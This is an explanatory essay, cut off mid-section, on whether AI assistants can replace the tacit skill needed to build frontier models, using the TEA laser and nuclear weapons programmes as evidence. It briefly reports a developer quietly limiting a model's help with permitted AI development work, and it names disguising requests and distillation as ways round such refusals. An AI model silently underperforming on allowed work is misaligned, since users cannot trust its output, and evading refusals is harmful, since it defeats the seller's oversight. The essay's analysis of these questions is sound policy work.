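# Can AI assistants replace the hands-on expertise needed to build frontier AI models?

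## What does it take to build a frontier model, and where does unwritten skill come in?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind the leading chatbots and coding tools. Only "a handful of companies and research labs" build the most powerful ones, according to *Leading AI companies*, a tracker from the research group Epoch AI. Chips and money explain much of that. Skill may explain some of the rest, because experienced developers know things about building these models that they have never written down. AI models have also become useful for building other AI models. If they can replace that experience, a company with chips and money but no experienced developers could catch up faster, and the firms that sell the models would have a reason to refuse that kind of help.

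### The stages and what they consume

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes building a model as a sequence of overlapping stages. In the first, developers and data workers collect a huge number of examples, mostly from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from.

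The next stage is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of those examples. Whenever it gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, linked so that they act as one machine. People in the field usually mean this stage when they talk about a training run. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant.

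Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks of whether the answer is right. Developers alternate between short rounds of training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Post-training needs less computation than pretraining but much more labour, and by early 2026 it accounted for a growing share of the improvement in new models. Finally, developers build software around the model, release it, and keep correcting it as users find problems.

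Computing power, or compute, is the most publicized input. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to build frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest AI data centre in its records in mid-2026 had computing power equivalent to roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and capital costs of $35 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

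Staff are a significant cost too, though estimates of their share vary by source and period. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI put research and development staff at 29–49% of the development cost, against 47–67% for hardware and a few per cent for energy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, hold that spending on compute far exceeds spending on researchers. The two claims are slightly at odds, but the models in the 2024 study are old and hardware budgets have grown enormously since. Payroll share is also a poor guide to scarcity, because a few dozen people can be a small part of the budget and still be the one thing a rival can't buy.

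How developers use their compute is a better clue to the role of knowledge. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' spending on research compute went to the final runs that produced released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was about 10% of roughly $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending, it was about 23% of $141 million and 12% of $216 million. These are shares of dollars, and the final runs' share of actual calculations would be somewhat higher, because failed jobs, debugging and idle time between tests make experiments use chips less efficiently. The estimates also have wide error bars. Still, all three companies spent most of the money on other work, including small-scale experiments, synthetic data, ideas that didn't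 work and models that were never released.

Much of the spending on compute, then, goes toward finding things out. A company that already knew the answers could avoid a lot of that spending, but whether it can get them depends on what form they take.

### Secret knowledge and tacit knowledge

Some of the answers are explicit knowledge: words, formulas, diagrams or code that a stranger could use. Much of it is in published papers, but its owners keep some of it secret. Other answers are tacit, meaning that nobody has written them down and perhaps nobody could.

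The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." His earlier essay *Tacit Knowing* (1962) illustrates the idea with everyday skills. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, or even while believing a wrong explanation. A medical student who has learnt every symptom in the textbook is still useless until she can recognise the disease at the bedside. A witness could pick a man out of a line-up at a glance, but the likeness the same witness assembled from the British police's file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features was only one clue among others.

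People do teach these skills, but Polanyi argued that a teacher's instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil has to close by his own intelligent effort. In doing so, the pupil discovers something the teacher was unable to tell him. This is why Polanyi thought apprenticeship was important. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes him as saying that an apprentice, by watching and copying, picks up the rules of the craft, "including those which are not explicitly known to the master himself".

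Polanyi eventually concluded that all understanding is ultimately tacit. That may be right as philosophy, but it is too broad to be much use here. If even reading a manual counts as tacit, we can't use the concept to separate what a rival lab could learn from a manual from what it couldn't. Researchers who study weapons programmes use a narrower definition. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) takes it from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", and which is therefore hard to pass on by wholly impersonal means such as documents or computer files.

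A lot hangs on that parenthesis. Knowledge that nobody *has* written down might be a single conversation away from becoming explicit. Knowledge that nobody *can* write down needs practice or contact every time. (The sociologist Harry Collins later divided the territory three ways, into knowledge that stays unwritten for social reasons, knowledge in the body, and knowledge that belongs to a community.)

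An example from Carrigan shows why tacit knowledge and secret knowledge are different problems. Soviet spies stole American bomb documents during the Second World War, which gave Soviet scientists explicit knowledge that had been secret. Decades later, Iran had the materials for its centrifuges and plenty of information on how to build them, yet a significant number of the machines went out of balance and, in the words of the head of its atomic agency, "turned to powder". Engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that were enough to unbalance a fast-spinning rotor. The technicians had not picked up the habit of wearing gloves from the information Iran had.

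However, the example also shows that tacit knowledge can be a real but fairly small obstacle. The advice to wear gloves is easy to put into words, but nobody had passed it on. Iran also worked it out alone, and Carrigan says it lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks in doing so.

AI development involves both kinds of knowledge. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, examines the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. These are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, often in several of those places at once. They range from ideas compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call to training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code.

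Most of that study concerns secrets and how to keep them, but its more relevant point here is that a stolen training recipe is useful only to an actor with the compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method that uses human ratings. Someone who stole the method before its inventors published it would have gained no working model, only a way to improve any model they were able to train. If tacit skill is involved, it is part of that ability to train a model.

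People in and around the industry talk as if building frontier models takes unwritten skill. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) observes that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, call smaller AI companies "incubators of tacit knowledge" that could feed later advances in models. Neither source measures this skill, and outsiders have trouble distinguishing it from secrecy because developers publish so little about how they build their best models. When a newcomer's model is worse than the leader's, the cause could be a technique the leader is hiding, skill the leader couldn't explain, or the newcomer having fewer chips.

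### Three senses of "help"

"AI can now help build AI" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them constantly.

The claim that AI helps people build models can mean that it speeds up experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster. That evidence predates December 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Whatever the current figure, this kind of claim is about people who could already do the job and now do it faster.

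Replacing expertise can mean that a model lets non-experts do expert work. Worry about this led several developers to add safeguards to new models in 2025, when they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In AI development, it would mean that a team with a model succeeds at something for which it would otherwise have had to recruit an expert. A useful word for this is "substitution". The more common term, "uplift", covers any improvement in what people do with a model compared with what they do without it, so a study can find large uplift and no substitution.

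Or it can mean that the model does the work itself, as an agent that plans, writes code, launches experiments and reads the results while people mostly watch.

Each claim needs its own test, because a good result on one test is weak evidence for the other claims. Researchers can measure a speed-up by giving experts the same tasks with and without the model. They can measure substitution by comparing an inexperienced team that has the model with a team that has the expert. They can test the last claim by giving the model the whole job and checking the result.

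Speeding up experts and substituting for them also have different effects on who can build a frontier model. A pure speed-up favours labs that are already ahead. If a lab has forty people who have run large training runs before, and a model makes each of them a quarter faster, the lab has in effect gained about ten more. A lab with no such people gains none. Substitution favours newcomers, who lack those experts. Full automation makes staff matter less for every lab, and leaves compute, data and access to the best model as the main advantages.

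### The argument for withholding help

In nuclear policy, nonproliferation means keeping weapons, and the means of making them, from spreading. In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's version for AI, a state tries to limit what rogue actors can do by securing AI's inputs, such as chips and research ideas, and its outputs, meaning model weights and finished systems. They compare chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to make a nuclear bomb. They concede that security good enough to keep out a superpower is implausible.

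Given that concession and the price of a training run, a shortage of unwritten skill could be the deciding obstacle only for well-funded companies and middling states that have the chips and the money but lack experienced staff. A terrorist cell has no data centre, so employing someone who understands pretraining would hardly help it. A superpower can train its own people or steal what it lacks. The companies and states in between can be called follower labs, meaning developers trying to reach a capability that a leading lab has already shown.

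Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated the capability, that cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms get more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring even if policy never changes. Export controls and rules on cloud access raise the cost again, which delays the spread for a limited time. Sytsma would use that time to work on safeguards and defences further downstream.

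Help from AI models is a new candidate for this kind of control. The industry sells it by subscription, and a seller can decline to provide it, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it limited how well its Claude Fable 5 model would assist with frontier model development, a step that Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, publicised and that the company, Fortune (2026) reported, later agreed to make visible to users. The case for doing so as a matter of nonproliferation has three steps:

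1. Unwritten skill limits who can build frontier models.
2. Help from AI models can replace that skill.
3. So withholding the help slows the spread of frontier AI.

It is an appealing argument, and every step could fail.

Unwritten skill would not be the limit if labs with enough chips and money but no experienced staff regularly reached the frontier using published papers and open code. It also would not be the limit if labs always ran out of compute before they got far enough to need experts. Finally, the knowledge that trailing labs lack might be secret rather than tacit, in which case one leaked document or talkative employee would supply it.

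AI assistants would fail to replace unwritten skill if they made experts faster but left less experienced teams well short of expert results. This might happen because models learn largely from what people have written. But models might also gain some of this skill through reinforcement learning, which is a kind of practice, since practice is how people gain tacit knowledge.

Besides the two premises above, the conclusion requires the seller to control the supply. A refusal does little to hinder a follower lab that can get equally good help from a rival company or from an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). The same is true if the lab can disguise its requests, or learn what it needs by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one. A delay also matters only in proportion to its length. Iran's missing gloves were a real gap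 in tacit knowledge, but they delayed the programme by only weeks.

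## Which kinds of tacit knowledge could an AI model supply?

Some gaps in know-how are easy to close, but others take months of visits, and some may never close through documents at all. The best-known evidence on these differences comes from sociologist Harry Collins's study of physicists trying to copy a laser. Collins later worked out which kinds of unwritten knowledge people could in principle write down, and he has been arguing for decades about which kinds a machine could have.

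### The TEA laser

A TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser makes powerful infrared pulses from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first got one working in 1968 and announced it in early 1970, after two years of military classification. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

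Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including unpublished drafts and internal reports, but none had got one to work. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Four of the twelve links he traced involved somebody moving for a longer stay. Some scientists went home after a visit, failed, and then visited or phoned again. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of somebody else's working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

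Part of the trouble was ordinary secrecy. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "always enough to show that you've done it", but never enough for anyone else to do it. University laboratories that saw each other as rivals would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, which hid things fairly well because the visitor didn't know what to ask.

But nobody was deliberately withholding some of the missing knowledge, because the people who had it didn't know they had it. Collins describes one case in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long. A long lead has high inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, and this laser runs on sudden pulses. Someone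 who had seen a working laser would copy the complicated metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, and so get a short lead whether or not they had thought about inductance.

Contact between laboratories could also mislead people. One source laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow them could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked well. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

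Collins returned to the lasers in a 1985 book, *Changing Order*. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, highlights the case of a scientist who already had one working laser and wanted to build a second. Building it was still surprisingly difficult, even though he had explicit instructions and his own earlier success to copy.

This is a small study of one device, and Collins concedes that he chose a case that was probably unusually good for illustrating his argument, because the work was experimental and the field was so new that nobody had learned its tricks as a student. The study shows only that written instructions can fail, even for competent professionals who have the money, the parts and a good idea of the physics, which is roughly the position of a well-funded follower lab.

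### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins admits in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his 2010 book, that his early papers conflated three things.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". The person who has it may be withholding it, or may not realise that someone else needs it. People could write it down, at least a bit at a time. Iran's gloves are an example, and Collins now thinks that much of what the laser builders knew was relational too. He also counts secrets as relational, though it is better to treat them separately when the question is how technology spreads.

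The capacitor lead is a hard case for this category. Thornton objects that it's odd to call it knowledge at all, since the builders got short leads by copying and nobody seems to have known that the length mattered. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) argues that if I know a trick and haven't told you, it is explicit knowledge for me and ignorance for you, so it isn't tacit for either of us. Both are fair objections to the term "tacit knowledge", but they make little difference to someone whose laser doesn't work, since one sentence would fix the problem once somebody could say it.

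Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body and brain, like the balance of Polanyi's cyclist. Polanyi gave a formula for it, in which the rider corrects a lean of angle α at speed v by steering along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human can ride by calculating that, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. Collins concludes that the obstacle is the human body, not the knowledge itself.

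Typing is a harder case. Skilled typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they first learned, but a machine can follow rules at full speed. Thornton replies that a machine's success doesn't change what typists know or how they know it. I think that's right, but it doesn't matter to an employer who only needs the typing done.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living in one. Collins's standard example, as Kiesling notes in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, is riding a bicycle in traffic, which depends on unspoken conventions that vary by place and time. In his hard case, the master baker, a machine can take over much of the work, but Collins says it can't take over judging how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable, because that depends on the people who eat the bread.

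Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He thinks they can't do this with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", but says this is not a prophecy. He stresses that the three kinds usually occur together, so it is a mistake to sort whole jobs into one kind or another.

### Five ways a model might supply it

Most obviously, a model could supply knowledge that is already written down. It is trained on far more text than any person could read, and *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes such systems as a way for people to access and reorganise what others have created. This suits relational knowledge that somebody has recorded in a place where the learner would never look. The British laser laboratories could have used this kind of help. Leaving aside the defence laboratory that most of them learned from, there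 were six laboratories, and in eight of the fifteen possible pairs, the two had not heard of each other's laser work. If they had all posted their notes, the struggling laboratory could have learned from a model trained on them that electrodes filed roughly from templates would do.

A model can't learn by reading what nobody has written down, and skills are often written down late. Some of the physicists thought the early laser articles would have misled a builder more than they helped, and a model trained on those articles would have passed on the same gaps. A much better article came out later, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When one American laboratory decided to build from it, the staff first phoned its authors to check the tolerances. Today a model can explain the capacitor lead because Collins has published the explanation several times. So a model's reading should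 help most with skills that were at the frontier a while ago.

Models can also learn from records of experts at work, such as code with its revision history, experiment logs and chat messages. These records can contain details the experts never noticed. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes "unrecognized knowledge", where an experimenter does something a certain way without realising that it matters and a visitor picks up the habit. Anyone who compared photographs of a few dozen working and failed lasers would have seen the short leads. Some evidence from customer support suggests that a model can pass on good workers' habits in this way.

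The sapphire case also shows the limits of records. Physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when struck. They measured this by the quality factor and reported values up to 400 million, while for about 20 years nobody in the West got past roughly 50 million. A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. They got above 100 million only after he returned in 1999 for another week of very long days. The leader of the Glasgow team recalled that "you hardly needed to exchange words", so a transcript of that week would have captured little of the most important moments.

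But the team had earlier wasted three weeks on a crystal the Russian had left behind, until he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that it had never been as good as he'd said. Better access to the records would have prevented that. Records can supply relational knowledge, along with whatever traces the other two kinds leave, if their owner shares them. A few developers have published logs of their large training runs, but most haven't.

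Answering questions during troubleshooting is the nearest equivalent to the visits and phone calls that passed on the knowledge needed to build the lasers. A model has some advantages over a physicist in 1971. It has no grant application to protect, and it doesn't become harder to reach as enquiries pile up, as the British defence laboratory did. One of the laser's inventors lost a full year of development to conferences and lectures. Answering questions this way helps with what Collins calls mismatched salience, where the expert doesn't think to mention something and the learner doesn't think to ask.

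However, a remote adviser knows only what the learner reports, and a physicist whose capacitor stood on the bench would not have mentioned its position. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from people who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser themselves. A model that has only read about training runs looks a lot like those people. Its lack of experience matters as much in AI development as in a laser laboratory, but distance matters less, because most of what developers work with is code, settings and logs, which a model can inspect for itself.

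A model could get some experience by running many small trials. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, grants that a deep learning system can play millions of games of chess against itself and become better than any human, and he finds this "a bit more like the human way" of acquiring expertise. He limits this point to games with completely defined rules. But the improved version of the TEA laser also came from trial and error. Its builders replaced rows of pins with fins, added trigger wires for a reason that turned out to be wrong, and found that the discharge improved. One of them had four contradictory theories of how it worked. An AI agent that ran hundreds of small training experiments could find useful tricks in the same way, including relational knowledge that no human has yet, and it might develop something like the skill in a typist's fingers.

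This requires cheap trials and clear results. A TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, which showed that it worked. Physicists building gravitational-wave detectors in the same period had no such clear test, because they still disagreed about whether a good detector should detect anything. Small training runs are more like the laser, since the model's error is easy to measure. But the largest runs cost too much to repeat for practice, and a trick that works on a small model can fail on a large one.

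Finally, the model could do the whole task, so that nobody on the team needs the skill. Collins calls the equivalent in experimental physics a "turnkey" method. One British laboratory got its TEA laser this way, buying one from Canada after failing to build its own. The buyer doesn't need the relational or somatic knowledge to make the product, but must still decide whether it is good enough, which takes the same kind of judgement as the baker's. A follower lab would also depend on the seller for the next one.

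### Collins's objection, and a reply

Collins thinks language models lack socialisation, which none of this fully provides. In his 2024 paper he argues that knowledge belongs to groups, and that people acquire it by being socialised, first in the family, then at school, then in specialised work. Language models learn from the internet instead, and their developers correct them afterwards.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply this to research. New ideas start in conversation within small groups of specialists who trust each other, and are written down only after those specialists have done much of the sorting. A model that learns from writing therefore learns about these ideas late. It can't catch up permanently, because research keeps producing new unwritten knowledge as older knowledge gets written down.

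Their main example is a paper attacking the standard method of detecting gravitational waves. Its author was a physics professor, and one specialist who read it called it "professionally done". The specialists Collins asked all decided to ignore it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and they thought that kind of argument was out of date. Hardly any of these reasons were written down as rules.

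Collins and Thorne also ran an experiment with the Monty Hall puzzle in April 2025. In the puzzle, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which holds a car and the other two a goat each. The host then opens another box to show a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne set their version after an apocalypse. All 20 models they asked recommended switching. Fourteen people replied, and the researchers kept ten of their answers. All ten raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat.

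This is fairly weak evidence. The people had just had the standard solution explained to them, which encourages them to look for a twist, and the question leaves out which prize the contestant wants. The models are also well out of date. Collins and Thorne predict that models will soon pass the test because people will have written about it, so a later success could hardly count against their view. Their paper also contains a counterexample to the idea that models fail whenever a question is new to the written record. Collins tried ChatGPT on a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and it handled the change perfectly. They write that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

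Collins himself offers the best reply to the broader argument. He has long held that thorough immersion in a group's language can make an outsider indistinguishable from a member, at least when members test them by asking questions. Collins and Thorne accept that a model able to handle speech might join a community of physicists and pick up understanding much as Collins did over 45 years. They say it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins also lacks, and they worry about who would control what it absorbed. These are reasons to think that bringing a model into the community would be hard and risky, but they don't show that membership involves anything beyond the right exposure, in the right order, with correction from people who know better.

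Some of Collins's critics doubt that there is any special barrier. Taber argues that if people can detect social cues, someone could in principle codify them and program them into a machine. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a social account of tacit knowledge does not need the "collective" part.

The reply applies well to AI labs because so much of their talk is typed. Collins and Thorne treat emails and texts between people who already know each other as a continuation of conversation. A leading lab could give a model its message archive, including years of arguments about what to try and what to ignore. A follower lab has no such archive, and it benefits from the leader's only if the leader trained the public model on it. So even if Collins is wrong about what models can learn, he could still be right about what a follower can get from one, because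 the follower may not have access to a model trained on such an archive.

### An odd training curve

Suppose a follower lab is three weeks into a large training run. The training curve, which plots the model's error during training, should slope down, but it jumped overnight and had fallen most of the way back by morning. The cause might be a bug that is damaging the model unnoticed, or a harmless patch of unusual data. The lab has to decide whether to stop, which wastes expensive computing time, or continue and risk wasting the whole run.

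Much of this problem is relational. An engineer who had used the same software might know that the jump appears every time a certain job restarts, and could explain this in one sentence. A model could give the same explanation if somebody had published it, or work it out by comparing the time of the jump with the logs. The somatic part is small, because experienced people may recognise a shape at a glance, but a model can read the numbers behind the curve. If the lab could spare the chips, the model could also rerun that stretch of training from a saved copy to see whether the jump came back.

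If those checks find no bug and the curve is still slightly higher than the team expected, somebody has to decide whether the difference matters. They can't look up the answer, because it depends on what the lab wants the model for, how much it would spend on a small improvement, and what people in the field have learned to ignore. This is the same kind of judgment as the baker's tolerance, and Collins's argument has some merit here. A model may also give the standard explanation when the details rule it out, a failure that Collins and Thorne call overshadowing. In a test they cite, GPT-4o was told that a dead cat had been put in a box with a nuclear isotope, and it gave a 50% chance of finding the cat alive.

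But a training run eventually produces a model that somebody can test. If a lab records odd training curves and how the finished models turned out, it can check its past judgements, and a person or an AI model can learn from the results without having been part of the community. A follower lab has few large runs to learn from, though, and the labs with many have little reason to share theirs.

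## What does the history of nuclear weapons show about unwritten knowledge?

Governments that wanted an atomic bomb had much stronger reasons to overcome gaps in their know-how than the physicists who couldn't copy a laser, and some had stolen documents or former insiders to help. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that making a bomb still takes a good deal of tacit knowledge, even though the physics is in textbooks. Their article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory, interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, and the record of how the bomb spread to other countries.

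### From forty people to 3,000

The physicists behind Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first American bombs, expected a fairly easy job. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join. Wigner thought that producing the plutonium was the only difficulty and that putting a bomb together afterward would be "easy and obvious". In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory, wrote that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first building plans, drawn up that autumn, had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

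Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from practical jobs that had looked simple. The physicists had expected to get one major component from the Army or Navy, then found that nobody made anything suitable. They needed people who could handle tiny samples of a new metal, so they hired an entomologist and other biologists. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium from the production reactors behaved differently from the first laboratory samples, and had to abandon one of their designs. When the work moved into fluid dynamics, even this very talented group struggled because "their work suffered from being too formal and mathematical". Geoffrey Taylor, an experienced British specialist, supplied most of the simple intuitions they lacked.

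Taylor's contribution sounds like tacit knowledge passed on through personal contact, but a lot of the rest doesn't. Somebody had to measure the behaviour of reactor plutonium once, for example, but could then have written it down briefly. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the physicists may only have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers could have given them. They think the historical evidence is against this explanation, but admit that historians hadn't been looking into the question. Los Alamos does show that experts in theory can badly underestimate practical work, and that this work can take many different skills.

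### What designers meant by judgement

By the 1980s, designing nuclear weapons had become so routine that some designers found it dull. Weapons designers had the world's fastest computers and programs, called "codes", of up to a million lines. If explicit knowledge could ever be enough to design a weapon, it should have been enough then.

Nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their computer codes didn't fully capture the physics. One said the codes explained "95 percent of physical phenomena at best; sometimes only 50 percent". The designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured force of a test explosion came within 25% of it. Where the codes fell short, they relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which results to trust, which approximations to make, and which of many small variations would matter.

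One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer with a background in relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Designers also relied partly on collective judgement. Younger designers took their simulation results to senior colleagues who had seen many tests, and no design went into production without extensive review.

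The clearest example is the routine work of judging damaged parts. Weapons have thousands of parts, and some inevitably got nicked or scratched in the factory. Throwing away or fully testing every scratched part would have cost far too much, so the factories reported the damage to the designers and asked them to decide whether it mattered, much as Collins's baker decides how far a loaf can fall short. In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system.

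The designers had a motive for saying all this, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that their skills would decay without testing was a good argument against a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi were aware of this motive, but they point out that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computer specialists, who had the most to gain from claiming that the codes were sufficient.

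A bigger limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, in which a small error could ruin the result. One source said that the physics of simpler designs is "quite forgiving". The interviews are therefore better evidence about what it takes to stay at the frontier than about what it takes to build a first working bomb.

Some evidence also doesn't depend on designers' opinions of themselves. The United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust the computer codes more and more. After testing resumed, one explosion showed that they had severely underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile. It isn't clear that the departed veterans would have caught the mistake, but the episode shows people becoming more confident in explicit knowledge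 while they were unable to check it by testing.

### Copying a bomb that already works

If documents were enough, a country with the right materials and a good description of a bomb should be able to build one without much trouble. MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the programmes after the American one are approximate, especially for the later and more secret programmes.

| Country | Programme began | First test or weapon | Years | Knowledge of an earlier design |
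|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Former Los Alamos staff |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known copying |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No known copying |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

The Soviet designers had about the best documents anyone could hope for. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description and diagram of the bomb in 1945. A physicist who joined the Soviet office for atomic espionage after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of reading notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb.

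The Soviet team had its own design under way but decided that copying the American bomb would be safer. Copying it still took four years. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people, which an official questioned as too many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that his colleagues had to do "all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans, and the engineering seems to have caused more trouble than the physics. In 1948 the project had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy. Fuchs's papers helped by giving the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

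Britain had not only information but also more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work", but they mostly couldn't avoid it. They could list the parts of the bomb very clearly, but no one had worked on every aspect of it, and knowing what a part should be like wasn't enough to make it. In 1944 the British had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working only on weapons. The British also changed the design twice, mainly because of safety worries about their own way of using the bomb, so it wasn't an exact copy of the American one.

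### What the dates can and can't measure

The number of years each country took to build a bomb doesn't measure how much tacit knowledge it lacked. Britain had former Los Alamos staff and took five years. The Soviet Union had documents but none of those staff, and took four. France had nobody with experience of designing a bomb, as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, and also took five. If a lack of tacit knowledge had determined how long a country took, Britain should have finished well ahead of the other two.

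Factors other than unwritten knowledge also mattered. Stalin gave the bomb top priority. In Britain, other parts of the state were reluctant to release skilled people for the project, and there was less money than in the Soviet Union for producing fissile material. France had to overcome political opposition and a belief that only a superpower could manage such a project. China's effort involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for and refine uranium. The starting dates are also debatable, since the Soviet Union had a small wartime project before 1945.

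MacKenzie and Spinardi stress that every later programme seems to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project, the original American wartime programme, even though the later ones knew that a bomb was possible. This is weaker evidence for the importance of unwritten knowledge than it sounds, because the Manhattan Project had enormous resources and perhaps the most talented group of physicists ever to work in one place. A poorer country might have taken longer even with perfect instructions.

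They accept much of this. Nearly all the programmes were producing fissile material while designing a weapon, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. They explicitly reject any conclusion of the form "it takes x months or years".

Livermore is a better test, because it could draw on the national stock of fissile material instead of producing its own. When it opened in September 1952, staff with security clearance could read what Los Alamos had written, but only a small minority of the staff had designed a weapon before. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

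A follower lab with plenty of chips and published papers is probably more like Livermore than like the Soviet Union of 1945. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so part of its delay came from trying something new. Overseas programmes seem to have succeeded with their first tests, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge as evidence against a strong version of their view. Tacit knowledge may also matter less after the first step, since three of the four countries that went from atomic to hydrogen bombs after the United States did it faster than the Americans had.

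### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge comes from Livermore. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. It wanted to know what an unspecified "Nth country" could do without access to secrets. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has collected the project's documents, parts of which are censored.

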